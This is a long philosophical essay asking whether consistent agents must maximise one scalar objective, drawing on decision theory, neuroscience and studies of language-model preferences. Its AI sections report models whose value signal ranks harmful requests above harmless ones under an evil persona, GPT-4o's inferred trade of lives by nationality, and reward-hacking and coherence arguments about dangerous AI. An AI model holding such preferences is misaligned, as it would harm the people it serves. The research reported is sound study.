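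Gambles complicate the example, because Tom can't average his factors. He could use a longer rule. For each way things may turn out, he multiplies the change in species by the new access score, adds the change in access multiplied by the old species score, and weights the total by the probability of that outcome. The sum of these weighted totals equals the difference in expected xy, so he would choose as a colleague who maximises expected xy does, though he still wouldn't score any plan or gamble by itself. A critic could fairly answer that Tom is now calculating differences in utility, and that only differences in a vNM function are meaningful, since its zero is arbitrary. With gambles included, then, Tom comes closer to having a scalar objective than he did when he only compared factors.

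### From the ranking to the mind

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, illustrate the general point with a bank machine. We can represent the machine as a human teller who never tires, but it doesn't follow that the machine is a human teller.

They also imagine Sherlock Holmes, whose preferences satisfy the axioms and reflect what he believes and wants. A blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences as they were. He now wants to endanger Irene Adler and is confident that a certain course of action would do it, yet he prefers, and takes, a course that keeps her safe. Because a theorem like Savage's works from his preferences, it still supplies the probabilities and utilities he had before the blow, which no longer match what he believes and wants.

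Someone might object that such a mind is impossible, since wanting a thing partly consists in being disposed to choose it. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this objection adds a premise the theorem lacks, one connecting desires with preferences. They argue that nobody has good evidence for this premise if it is an empirical claim about people, and that we learn nothing interesting about desire from it if it is true by definition.

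The strongest empirical version of the claim is that people's preferences satisfy the axioms and that the resulting functions describe their actual beliefs and desires. Yet many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries but not on a $2,295 computer. One could add to their utility a special pleasure in proportionally large bargains. But if utility includes every impulse and bias, it becomes "just the residue of preference once belief is factored out". A weaker version is that expected utility is a good approximation. Meacham and Weisberg answer that rival theories fit the experiments better, among them cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and judge gains and losses from a reference point. They acknowledge that some economists dispute this.

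The scalar claim is only about agents that choose consistently, so the grocery shoppers don't count against it. It depends on a third version, that if an agent's preferences satisfied the axioms, the resulting function would describe what the agent wants. Meacham and Weisberg object that there are many ways to end up with consistent preferences. A person might combine beliefs and desires by some rule other than expected utility, or have beliefs and desires that don't come in numerical amounts. They compare the claim to saying that perfectly utilitarian humans would have no bodily desires, which we have no evidence for or against because we have never met such people.

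This objection is weaker for agents whose workings are known. Anyone who watches Ruth at her desk has excellent evidence that the product drives her choices. But that evidence comes from watching her and doesn't depend on a representation theorem.

The other option is to define "utility" as whatever the theorem supplies. Every agent that satisfies the axioms then has a utility function, including Tom. Meacham and Weisberg write this sort of utility with an asterisk to distinguish it from desire in the ordinary sense. The definition is permissible, but a pluralist who learns that she maximises utility* learns only that her preferences satisfy the axioms, which she may already have known. Meacham and Weisberg also consider offering utility* as a more precise replacement for the ordinary notion of desire, but they argue that it would be a poor one because most people violate the axioms and so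 would have no desires* at all.

### Leonard and Maurice

The philosopher Lyle Zynda showed in 2000 that even a perfect expected utility maximiser's choices can be matched by an agent that uses different numbers internally. Suppose Leonard gives a wet decade a probability of 0.6 and a dry one 0.4. A boardwalk is worth 10 to him if the decade is wet and 2 if it is dry, so its expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8.

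Maurice measures belief on a scale from 1 to 10. Where Leonard has a probability p, Maurice has 9p + 1, so his belief in a wet decade is 6.4 and his belief in a dry one is 4.6. These aren't probabilities even after rescaling, because they add up to 11 although certainty is 10. He also combines beliefs with utilities by a different rule. He multiplies each utility by the belief, subtracts the utility from the product, and adds the results. For the boardwalk he gets (6.4 × 10 − 10) + (4.6 × 2 − 2) = 61.2, which is nine times Leonard's figure. The ratio is the same for every option, so the two men have identical preferences.

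Descriptions that assign different beliefs and utilities can fit the same preferences, so it is disputed whether they describe different minds or the same mind in different ways. Constructivists about utility, who hold that probabilities and utilities only summarise preferences, can say that there is no difference, because the preferences are the same. Realists, who hold that beliefs and utilities help to cause preferences, need a different answer. Zynda argued that only what the alternative descriptions have in common is real, which many readers took to mean the order in which someone ranks events by likelihood. Meacham and Weisberg think this leaves out too much, because people also differ in how much more likely they find one thing than another, and such differences help to explain, for example, how long they deliberate before a bet.

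The philosopher Edward Elliott develops another answer in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, where he compares belief with length. Lengths in metres add up when someone lays two rods end to end. If one instead recorded each length as 10 to the power of its number of metres, the numbers for the two rods would multiply. Laws that mention length would then change form. For example, Hooke's law, on which the force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to the distance stretched, would become a law about powers, although the springs would be no different.

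For Elliott, two decision theories describe the same psychology if a dictionary between them meets two conditions. It must translate each independent ingredient, such as belief or utility, separately and number by number, and the translated ingredients must always produce the same preferences as the originals. Leonard and Maurice meet both conditions, so they count as one psychology in two notations. Their dictionary turns each probability p into 9p + 1, leaves utilities unchanged, and preserves preferences for every combination of beliefs and utilities.

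Pauline fails it. She thinks wet and dry decades equally likely, but any outcome matters to her 1.2 times as much as it does to Leonard if the decade is wet, and 0.8 times as much if it is dry. She scores the boardwalk at 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 6.8, as Leonard does, and agrees with him about every other option. But no dictionary can translate his utilities into hers number by number, because his 10 would have to become 12 in one case and 8 in the other. Elliott counts descriptions like Leonard's and Pauline's as rivals. If utilities and beliefs are real, at most one of these descriptions is true of any given person, and that person's preferences don't determine which.

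A harder case is someone whose degrees of belief in the two kinds of decade are 0.36 and 0.16, the squares of Leonard's probabilities, and whose attitude to risk cancels the difference by taking square roots. On the usual reading this is also a rival, because the person has an attitude to risk that Leonard lacks. Elliott allows another reading, on which Leonard's probabilities describe a state coarsely, and having these low beliefs with this attitude to risk is one specific way of being in that state.

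Elliott's realism also doesn't require anyone to multiply probabilities by utilities and add up the results, since that is only one way beliefs and utilities could determine preferences. So Tom doesn't refute realism merely by calculating differently from Ruth. The realist still has to show that something in Tom plays the role of U.

### Applying the test to values

Elliott's draft is mainly about beliefs, so what follows about values is an inference from it. One theory is that a single quantity, U, drives the park authority's choices. Another is that the authority has two concerns, species and access, with strengths a and b, which together lead it to choose as if it maximised xᵃyᵇ. When a and b are both 1, the theories predict the same choices.

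Some differences between such theories are only notational. The functions log x + log y and xy rank plans whose outcomes are certain in the same order, so neither a pluralist nor a defender of the scalar claim can establish how many concerns an agent has by writing U as a sum of two terms or as a single letter.

But the two theories also differ in substance, because the two concerns can vary independently. If a botanist joins the board, a might rise to 2 while b stays at 1. If the botanist leaves and a cycling campaigner arrives, b might rise instead. On the single-quantity theory, U simply changes from xy to x²y and later to xy². That theory can describe each change afterward, but it doesn't explain why U changes in these ways rather than others. As with the squared beliefs, U is a coarse description of preferences that an agent could have in different ways. The board has them by having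 two concerns, and a clerk could have them by having a single target.

The vNM theorem can't distinguish these two ways, because it uses only the authority's preferences at one moment, and the two differ in what would change those preferences. Evidence to tell them apart has to come from elsewhere, such as from altering one concern while holding the other fixed, or from measurements inside a brain or a model.

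### The case for looking only at choices

Many economists would say that this search for causes is irrelevant. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage argued in 1948 that expected utility theory describes how people behave in certain decisions. In their view, people choose as if they calculated expected utilities, and it doesn't matter whether anyone reports doing so or whether psychologists could find any sign of it. On this approach, xy models Tom as well as it models Ruth.

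Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer took a more radical position in their 2008 defence of "mindless economics". Moscati (2021) reports in *On the recent philosophy of decision theory* that they treat "utility maximization" and "choice" as synonyms, and hold that someone prefers one thing to another if and only if they would choose it when given the opportunity. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2012) attribute three claims to them: that only choices should count as evidence for an economic theory, that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory, and that economists should ideally describe choices as the maximisation of some objective function.

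If maximising U means only choosing as U ranks, then every agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms and who acts on them maximises U. The scalar claim would then follow, with no further question about what drives the agent. Leaving out an agent's inner workings has some merit, since it lets economists apply the same models to people, companies and pigeons, which work very differently inside.

Dietrich and List reject all three claims. They argue that a theory's content can go beyond the evidence for it. For example, archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Things can also exist even if nobody can observe them directly, as electrons do. They call the insistence on an objective function the "maximization dogma". Whether the best explanation of someone's behaviour involves maximising a single function is an empirical matter, and theories in which people follow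 simple rules of thumb are legitimate competitors.

Dietrich and List themselves hold that preferences and beliefs are as real as electrons, because the best economic theories refer to them and scientists normally accept whatever their best theories refer to. Moscati objects that it isn't settled which theory is best. If the best theory is one based on rules of thumb, the same argument would imply that the rules are real and the preferences are not. So even if Dietrich and List's argument is accepted, it supports a real scalar objective only for agents whose choices are best explained by a theory with a utility function. Tom is not such an agent, because the best explanation of his choices is his rule about factors.

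### Several desires and no overall attitude

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends the economists' reading in a way that helps the pluralist. She agrees with many philosophers that people act on real beliefs and desires, which explain what they do, but she denies that the preferences and utilities in decision theory are among those desires.

Thoma's main example is her own choice between coffee and tea. She usually has coffee because she prefers the taste, but before an important meeting she has tea because she wants to stay calm. These two desires explain her choices on many different mornings. To represent all those choices with one function, a decision theorist has to rank whole mornings, including the drink, the meeting and everything else that could make a difference. Thoma doubts that she has any attitude towards a whole morning, because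 when she is half asleep and there is no meeting, she thinks of coffee and makes some.

One might reply that she could hardly choose so consistently unless she weighed everything up and arrived at an overall verdict. Thoma's answer is that she could have learned good habits, so that on the day of a meeting something stops her before she reaches for the coffee. One may call this unconscious weighing if one likes. But the weighing can end directly in a choice, and adding an overall attitude between the weighing and the choice explains nothing more. She cites a model from psychology in which people attend to one aspect of an option at a time and choose once their running evaluation crosses a threshold, perhaps before they have considered every aspect. (The running evaluation is itself a single quantity, so this model is less help to a pluralist than Thoma's other examples. But it isn't an evaluation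 of everything that matters to the person, as U is meant to be.)

An overall preference also explains little by itself. Thoma imagines a child who swaps one trading card for another and, when an adult asks why, says she preferred the new one. The adult wanted to know what she liked about the card, such as whether it completed a set or was just prettier.

Premise 4 of the argument for the scalar claim also appeals to parsimony, but Thoma uses parsimony to support the opposite conclusion. She keeps the several desires as the explanation and drops the overall quantity. Her version seems better for an agent like the one in her example, where there is independent reason to believe in the desires but not in the total. It wouldn't be better for Ruth, who does calculate a total. Because Thoma argues only that the total is unnecessary, her argument would lose its force if someone found one.

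### What is left for constructivists to find

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2015) argues that treating beliefs and utilities as psychologically real is preferable for describing agents, but that saying how agents ought to choose requires the reading on which beliefs and utilities merely represent preferences. The scalar claim describes what pluralists are already pursuing, so by Okasha's distinction its defenders should mean something psychologically real by "utility". They then need evidence that the agent has it.

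They might instead appeal to the norm that rational agents ought to maximise expected utility, and argue that a rational pluralist must therefore have adopted utility as her aim. The philosopher James Dreier, a constructivist, pointed out that "maximise expected utility" is empty as advice. If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, whatever she prefers already has the higher expected utility, because the function was constructed that way. If they don't, she has no such function to maximise. She can usefully take from the theory only the advice to make her preferences satisfy the axioms, which doesn't mention any quantity. The park authority can follow that advice by thinking harder about marshes and paths.

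Constructivism may well be the right view of utility, and it seems to be enough for much of economics. But it does not support the belief that pluralists have a hidden objective. On a constructivist reading, U summarises the authority's preferences between plans and gambles. The authority can know all of those preferences, and U adds no further information about its aims. Saying that the authority "really" maximises U means that its preferences satisfy the axioms, which a pluralist who accepts the axioms has already said about herself.

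Gul and Pesendorfer hold that theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. If they are right, "the authority pursues U" and "the authority cares about species and access, and balances them like this" are one theory in different words, so parsimony can't favour the single objective.

### When fitting the pattern is all there is

Interpretationists about the mind try to treat desires as real without requiring a separate inner quantity. They think the interpretation that makes the best sense of a person settles what that person believes and wants. David Lewis, the best-known philosopher in this tradition along with Donald Davidson, described decision theory as the core of our common-sense theory of persons. If an agent's choices fit the pattern of maximising U, an interpretationist might conclude that the agent wants U, and that fitting such a pattern is all it takes to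 want something. Ruth and Tom would then want the same thing, whatever calculations they make. Interpretationism is probably the best philosophical support for the scalar claim, because it closes the gap that Meacham and Weisberg found between the theorem and the mind.

Lewis himself didn't think that fitting the choices was enough. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, works through his argument with an imaginary man called Karl. Take three ways the world might be that are alike in everything Karl does and perceives. On one interpretation he gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and they are worth 3, 6 and 9 to him. Their average value, weighted by probability, is

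(0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 9) / 0.6 = 7.

Another interpretation gives the three possibilities probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0, and values of 7, 7 and 5. The average is again 7. Karl can neither perceive nor bring about any difference between the three, so only the average affects what he does, and the two interpretations predict the same behaviour whatever evidence he receives. But on the first interpretation he values the third possibility most and thinks it the likeliest of the three, while on the second he values it least and is certain that it is false.

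Lewis's remedy was a principle of charity. Among the interpretations that fit a person's choices, the better ones attribute attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who has lived that person's life. He also held that desires are inner states with typical causes and effects, and that a pattern in someone's choices is only part of the evidence for them.

*Radical interpretation and decision theory* argues that existing representation theorems can't identify an agent's beliefs and desires without a principle of charity. Richard Jeffrey's theorem, which both Lewis and Davidson relied on, places relatively weak conditions on an agent's preferences but leaves open which of two things the agent thinks more likely. For example, it might not settle whether someone thinks it more likely that she will have a successful career and it will snow in London, or that she will have a successful career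 and it will snow in Copenhagen. Savage's theorem yields a unique probability function, but it requires preferences over impossible acts, which an interpreter can't offer anyone as options. Other theorems require facts about the agent's mind that no choice could reveal. The vNM theorem avoids having to derive probabilities by taking them as given, but an interpreter then has to know that the agent believes them.

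An interpretationist studying the park authority has to choose between at least two interpretations that fit its choices. The authority may want as much U as possible and be mistaken about its own values, or it may care about species and access and balance them in a certain way. Charity favours the second interpretation. The officials say that the marsh matters to them in its own right, they grieve when it dries out, and they look for ways to protect it that leave access alone. On Davidson's version of the principle, an interpreter should make what people sincerely say come out true as far as possible, and only the second interpretation does that for the officials. An interpretationist could still add that the authority wants more U, since its choices fit that pattern too, but wanting U would then consist in caring about species and access and balancing them in that way.

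## What has been found inside brains and language models

Evidence that one quantity drives an agent must show that something inside the agent tracks overall value across different kinds of good, and that altering it changes the agent's choices accordingly. Ruth, the clerk who multiplies each plan's scores for species and access, meets both conditions. Her notes contain the products, and if someone changes the 24 beside her current plan to a 30, she will keep that plan over an alternative that scores 25.

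A signal that an observer can read from a system may have no effect on the system's behavior. Suppose Tom, who never multiplies, keeps one list of the logarithms of every species score and another of the logarithms of every access score. Adding a plan's two entries would rank sure plans exactly as Ruth's products do, but Tom never adds them. Researchers looking for value inside a brain or a computer model often do the adding themselves, by taking a weighted sum of many recorded signals, so they also need to check that the system uses the result. Even if a total decides every choice, other things may also matter to the agent.

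### Value signals in the brain

Much of the evidence from brains concerns monkeys choosing between drinks. In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) offered monkeys different juices in varying amounts and recorded single cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. They inferred the juices' relative value from the monkeys' choices. If a monkey offered one drop of grape juice or three of apple chooses each equally often, a drop of grape is worth three of apple. A cell that tracks value on a common scale should then respond equally whichever the monkey chooses, although the taste and volume differ.

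The laboratory, at Washington University in St. Louis, describes three groups of cells in its summary. Some track the value of an individual offer, some the value of the juice the monkey chooses, and some only which juice it chooses. The chosen-value cells come closest to a common currency, because they follow one scale whichever juice the monkey takes. But *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* classes chosen value as an output of the decision and the values of the separate offers as its input, so the signal that looks most like overall value may be a result of the choice and not its cause.

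These cells seem to respond to value, not just to taste or smell. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, a review of theories about the region, describes cells that responded to an odour associated with a juice, but responded less once the animal had drunk its fill of that juice. The odour was the same, but the juice was presumably worth less to the animal.

In people, brain scans suggest a scale that covers more than drinks. Levy and Glimcher (2012), in *The root of all value*, start from the economists' view that people choose as if they had put all rewards on one scale. From a meta-analysis, they suggest that part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low at the front of the brain, is the main area representing such a scale. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, a 2023 review, lists studies in which the same regions responded to money, smells, tastes, attractive faces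 and natural scenes. In one study, activity in part of this area tracked the rate at which people traded money against attractive faces. This is better evidence for a common scale than a shared response is, because such a scale has to determine how much of one reward a person would trade for another. Still, a scan measures the combined activity of many cells, so separate groups of cells for money and for faces could look like a single signal.

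Critics of the common-currency reading propose that brains do not, by default, represent value on a common numerical scale and choose by it. They argue that because experimenters infer how much a monkey values a juice from its behavior, anything that rises and falls with its choices, such as attention or excitement, can be mistaken for value. They also note that many psychological models of choice contain no values. A shopper might compare two phones by price, and look at battery life only if the prices are close, without scoring either phone. Recordings give the critics some support, since orbitofrontal cells often don't seem to encode value independently of other information, as *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* notes.

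Interfering with the cells is a better test of whether they contribute to choices than recording them. Passing a weak electric current through the monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex disrupted their comparison of values without altering the values of the offers. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, used light to switch off part of the orbitofrontal cortex in mice that were choosing between juices. The relative values of the juices then changed erratically, and the mice chose less consistently. If activity there merely followed choices made elsewhere, switching it off should have made no difference.

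Other experiments make it harder to locate the deciding signal in one place. Switching off the medial part of the orbitofrontal cortex did not affect economic choice. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* reports that damaging or inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex has produced conflicting results, and that value signals also exist in several other regions where similar interventions influence decisions. These experiments don't settle whether the brain has several copies of one signal, which would fit the scalar claim, or several signals that favor different options, which would not. The juice experiments are also a narrow test, because both juices relieve thirst, so a monist and a pluralist would both expect a monkey to have a common scale for them.

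### Altering a value signal in a language model

Researchers can alter a language model far more precisely than a brain. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks, including mathematics, coding, fiction and harmful requests, and let them choose which one to do. The researchers used these choices to fit a utility for each task, then looked for a linear probe that would predict those utilities. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

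On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the researchers tested the probe on a topic they had left out of its training data, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87. To see whether the signal affects choices, they added the probe's direction to Gemma's activations for the text of one task and subtracted it for the other. At the strongest settings they reported, Gemma chose the task with the added direction about 99% of the time. A random direction of the same size had no effect. Gemma therefore seems to pass both tests, at least for choices between tasks.

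Although the signal can sway Gemma's choices, they don't seem to depend on it as Ruth's depend on her products. When Gilg and colleagues removed the direction from Gemma's activations, the model made the same choice in 98–99% of pairs. They suggest that the computation behind each choice is spread over many other directions. They also allow that removing one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to test this, although removing random directions altered more of the choices.

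In a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, adding the direction to Qwen at a strength similar to those used on Gemma shifted its choices by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 for Gemma, even though the probe read Qwen's utilities more accurately. Much stronger pushes shifted them by no more than 17 points. Qwen may still make use of value, because the direction that reads value best may be a poor one to push along. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) finds that this can happen with other concepts, such as truthfulness. In its tests, the cosine between the direction that read a concept best and a more effective one for steering was only 0.25 to 0.46, so less than half of each push went the useful way. Pushing harder made up only part of the loss before side effects became too large.

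A signal that has nothing to do with value can also control choices. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), pushing a model's activations along an axis from pain to pleasure changed its leaning between options 2 and 3 only modestly, and hardly at all when the push was small. Pushing along the axis that directly favours the answer "2" over the answer "3" had a strong effect. That axis controls the choice by acting directly on the answer, as someone moving Ruth's pen would.

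Even Gemma's direction may track something broader than preference, such as approval or assent, because the same probe also separates true statements from false ones. Gilg and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues (2025), who found a single axis in another model that controls judgements of value, sentiment and truth.

The previous test for telling two concerns from a single target was to alter one concern while holding the other fixed. Gilg and colleagues did something close to this by changing a model's instructions. When they told a model that it adored cheese, it chose tasks about cheese more often, and the probe's scores for those tasks rose. They then set two likings against each other, for example by telling the model that it loved cheese but found mathematics tedious, and offering it a mathematics problem about cheese. Over 48 such conditions, the changes in the probe's scores correlated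 with the changes in the model's choices at 0.88. So there were two likings that the researchers could adjust separately, and one signal that followed their combined effect. That is what one would expect to find in an authority with two concerns and a running total. (The likings came from instructions, however, so they may reveal more about how a model plays a part than about what it values otherwise.)

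The signal also changes with the character a model plays. The probe scored responses to harmful requests below responses to harmless ones when Gemma played its usual assistant, and above them when it played an evil character. The same direction can therefore represent opposite rankings, and the researchers found no clear sign of a further set of preferences shared by all the characters. Anyone who claims that the model has a scalar objective would have to specify which character's objective it is.

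### What a good fit to choices shows

Gilg and colleagues took their method of measuring utilities from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which asked whether language models have coherent values. Mazeika and colleagues compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer and required them to answer "A" or "B". They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options.

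A model doesn't always give the same answer, so the researchers treated the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time.

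More capable models fitted this description better. In the largest ones, preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes had less than a 1% chance of forming a cycle. The utility of a gamble also came closer to the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. In larger models, linear probes predicted preferences nearly as well as directly fitted utilities. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". The probes show that the utilities can be read from the models' activations, but the researchers didn't alter those activations to test whether the models use the utilities.

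The park authority that maximises expected xy has two ultimate values, yet it would pass the consistency tests perfectly. A close fit is therefore evidence that a model is not answering at random, but it is not evidence against the model being a consistent pluralist.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, confirmed part of this with 20 models that had to start work on whatever they chose. Cycles again became rarer and preferences stronger as capability rose. To explain choices between questions, the researchers fitted a score that sums contributions from 15 features. A high chance that the honest answer would be unwelcome lowered a question's score by 310 points, enough for it to lose about 86% of contests with an otherwise equal question. A lot of scope for a helpful answer raised the score by 204 points. The total works like a utility, but the researchers built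 it from separate considerations, as an observer might for a pluralist.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a harder test and found less consistent preferences. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, ranging from least to most desirable, and had models compare each version with the same 30 statements. A model with consistent preferences should never choose a better version less often than a worse one against the same statement. On average, only 59.5% of the comparisons kept this order across all seven versions, although the models picked the better version about 97% of the time when they compared two versions directly. With reasoning switched off, the share that kept the order was 25% for the smallest GPT-5.4 model, 54% for the middle one and 41% for the largest. Letting them reason first raised these figures to 58%, 74% and 59%.

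The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure. Curves that only rose or only fell still fitted the results closely, with an average R² of 0.93. The conflict with Wang and colleagues over capability may also be smaller than it looks, because three outcomes picked at random often differ greatly in value, whereas neighbouring steps on a ladder differ only slightly. Ladders therefore reveal inconsistencies that don't show up in random triples. A single function seems to approximate these models' choices well, but the vNM theorem requires preferences that fit exactly.

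The inferred preferences also depend on the format of the question. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o's answers that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o about the same set of countries on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, and it chose "No preference" for every pair. When they removed the midpoint, unequal preferences reappeared. Mazeika and colleagues had found that the utilities stayed much the same across many other variations, including seven languages, typing errors and different labels for the options, but those variations kept the forced choice.

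Neither format is clearly right. A model may have learned in training to say that all lives are equal, so the neutral answer could hide a real tendency. A forced choice can make a model with no preference appear to rank the outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues found that models without a clear preference often give the same letter whichever outcome it stands for. They treated this as indifference, and averaging over both orders records it as a tie, but a model that couldn't compare the two outcomes might answer the same way. The small-improvement test, which checks whether a slightly better version of one outcome breaks the tie, could help tell these cases apart.

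If the fitted utilities measure something a model pursues, the model should do better work when an outcome it ranks highly is at stake. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven models. The utilities again fit well, predicting 94% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without knowing what was at stake. Excluding ties, they preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

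Entries written after a direct appeal for effort won 77% of their comparisons, so the models could have done better work. They also responded to what the sponsor would fund. When the sponsor would fund a harmful cause, their entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries for a competition that named no cause. The models may not have treated an imaginary prize as something their work could bring about, and their response to harmful causes may have been a habit from training. But a defender of the scalar claim then has to explain why the supposed objective determines a model's answers about imaginary outcomes and not its work towards them.

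## Whether a utility function can be fitted to any behaviour

How much we learn about an agent from a utility function that closely fits its choices depends on how easily the fit could have failed. If an observer may describe outcomes in as much detail as they like, some utility function fits every agent, including agents that nobody would say want anything.

### A utility function for a twitching robot

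Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this objection against the argument that a highly capable AI system must look like an expected utility maximiser and must therefore be dangerous. Take any policy π, meaning a rule that gives an action for every history h, where a history is everything the agent has observed and done so far. Now define

U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise,

and add up U over time. An agent that follows π gets 1 at every step, and no behaviour can get more than that, so π maximises U.

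The definition works for any π. It covers an agent that always takes the option labelled "A" and a robot that only twitches. Even if random numbers drive the robot's motors, U can reward exactly the twitches that happened. One LessWrong commenter called this the Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function, after the story of a man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet holes.

Another commenter pointed out that the definition needs a correction if the agent's life can end. Suppose the robot's policy is to twitch twice and then roll off a table and break. Following the policy earns 3. If the robot stays on the table at the third step, it earns nothing for that step, but it can then follow the policy for seven more steps and finish with 9, so the policy doesn't maximise U. The fix is to give no utility from the first departure onward, which leaves the robot that stays on the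 table with only 2. Shah replied that he had been assuming an endless life, for which either version works.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gets the same result with penalties. Any action the policy might take earns 0 and any other action earns −1. Since no reward is positive, the agent can never make up for a penalty. This reward also makes a policy that chooses at random optimal, but any other policy that takes only actions the first might take is then optimal too. For a robot that might make any movement at any moment, the reward is always 0 and every policy is optimal.

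### What the vNM theorem has that this lacks

Under the vNM theorem, not all behaviour can be fitted with a utility function, because the theorem starts from a fixed set of outcomes and a full set of preferences, and a single inconsistent preference can rule out every utility function.

Shah's construction changes both inputs by treating whole histories as the outcomes and using only the agent's behaviour as evidence of its preferences. Since a history happens only once, the behaviour shows that the agent ended up with this history when it could have had others. Ranking that history at the top can't create a cycle. If the agent also knows exactly what each action will lead to, there are no lotteries for continuity and independence to constrain. The only remaining condition is transitivity, which the ranking satisfies.

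Either change alone would leave the theorem some content. Someone who answers questions about every pair of histories may still have circular preferences. If outcomes are described only by hectares of marsh and numbers of visits, an observer may see the park authority pay to swap one plan for another and then pay to swap back.

Shah concludes that inferring an agent's goals from the theorem requires a further premise about which outcomes the agent cares about. He thinks this premise may be true of the AI systems people will build, but that would be a fact about those systems and their builders. In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), Grace accepts that coherence is compatible with any behaviour, but expects agents that start with ordinary preferences to end up with more consistent versions of them rather than a preference for twitching.

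Some defenders of Yudkowsky answer that he assumed an agent with goals, rather than trying to derive the goals from coherence, and argued that it would pursue them as an expected utility maximiser does. That may be right, but it doesn't help the scalar claim, because a pluralist can likewise assume an agent with two goals.

### The traveller who goes round in a circle

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, examined what "coherent" could mean for behaviour that unfolds over time. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, imagines someone who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. The traveller is back at the start and $150 poorer. Whether this is incoherent depends on what the traveller's preferences are about, and Ngo considers two definitions:

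1. The agent has preferences over states, which are snapshots of the world at one moment. It wants to spend its time in the states it prefers, whatever order they come in and whatever happened before.
2. The agent has preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are trajectories, which are complete sequences of states and actions from beginning to end.

On the first definition, the traveller has circular preferences. On the second, the traveller may simply prefer trajectories that include a round trip.

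The first definition seems to be the one that gives the usual examples of incoherence their force, but it rules out many ordinary aims. Suppose an author wants at least one person to read her book in every year of the next thousand. No snapshot shows whether she has succeeded, because in any given year the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Someone who wants to play a whole song won't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that they played the rest. Keeping a promise is similar, since it depends on what somebody said earlier. Ngo thinks that almost everyone cares about trajectories to some extent. (One could object that the laws of physics are reversible, so the present state of the universe contains a trace of everything that has happened. Ngo answers that preferences over states would then be as permissive as preferences over trajectories.)

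The second definition allows all these aims, but it also allows any other behaviour, because whatever an agent did, some preference over trajectories ranks the one the agent actually followed first.

The first definition is nearly as permissive when an observer has only behaviour to go on. An agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything without acting against its preferences. An observer who doesn't know what the agent believes can also explain any action by supposing a strange enough belief. For example, the traveller may have expected each city to offer something that the last one lacked. The traveller also never returns to exactly the same state, because they are older and remember the trip. An observer can conclude that the traveller's preferences are circular only by ignoring such differences, and no coherence theorem specifies which differences to ignore.

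Ngo suggests no longer using formal coherence to predict real behaviour, and talking instead about goal-directedness, which is more openly a matter of judgement. He later added that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the broad argument.

### Which differences make a different outcome

Philosophers call this the problem of outcome individuation, and they debated it well before anyone applied it to AI. John Broome's example is a man who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing. His preferences seem circular. He can reply that staying at home after turning down Rome is one outcome, and staying at home after turning down the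 mountains is another, worse one. His preferences then cover four outcomes instead of three and are no longer circular.

The reply is reasonable in his case. But if everyone may split outcomes whenever they like, nobody can violate transitivity. Broome therefore counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice might be such a difference, while the day of the week usually isn't. Susan Hurley similarly argued that the axioms have content only when combined with substantive limits on what an agent could intelligibly care about.

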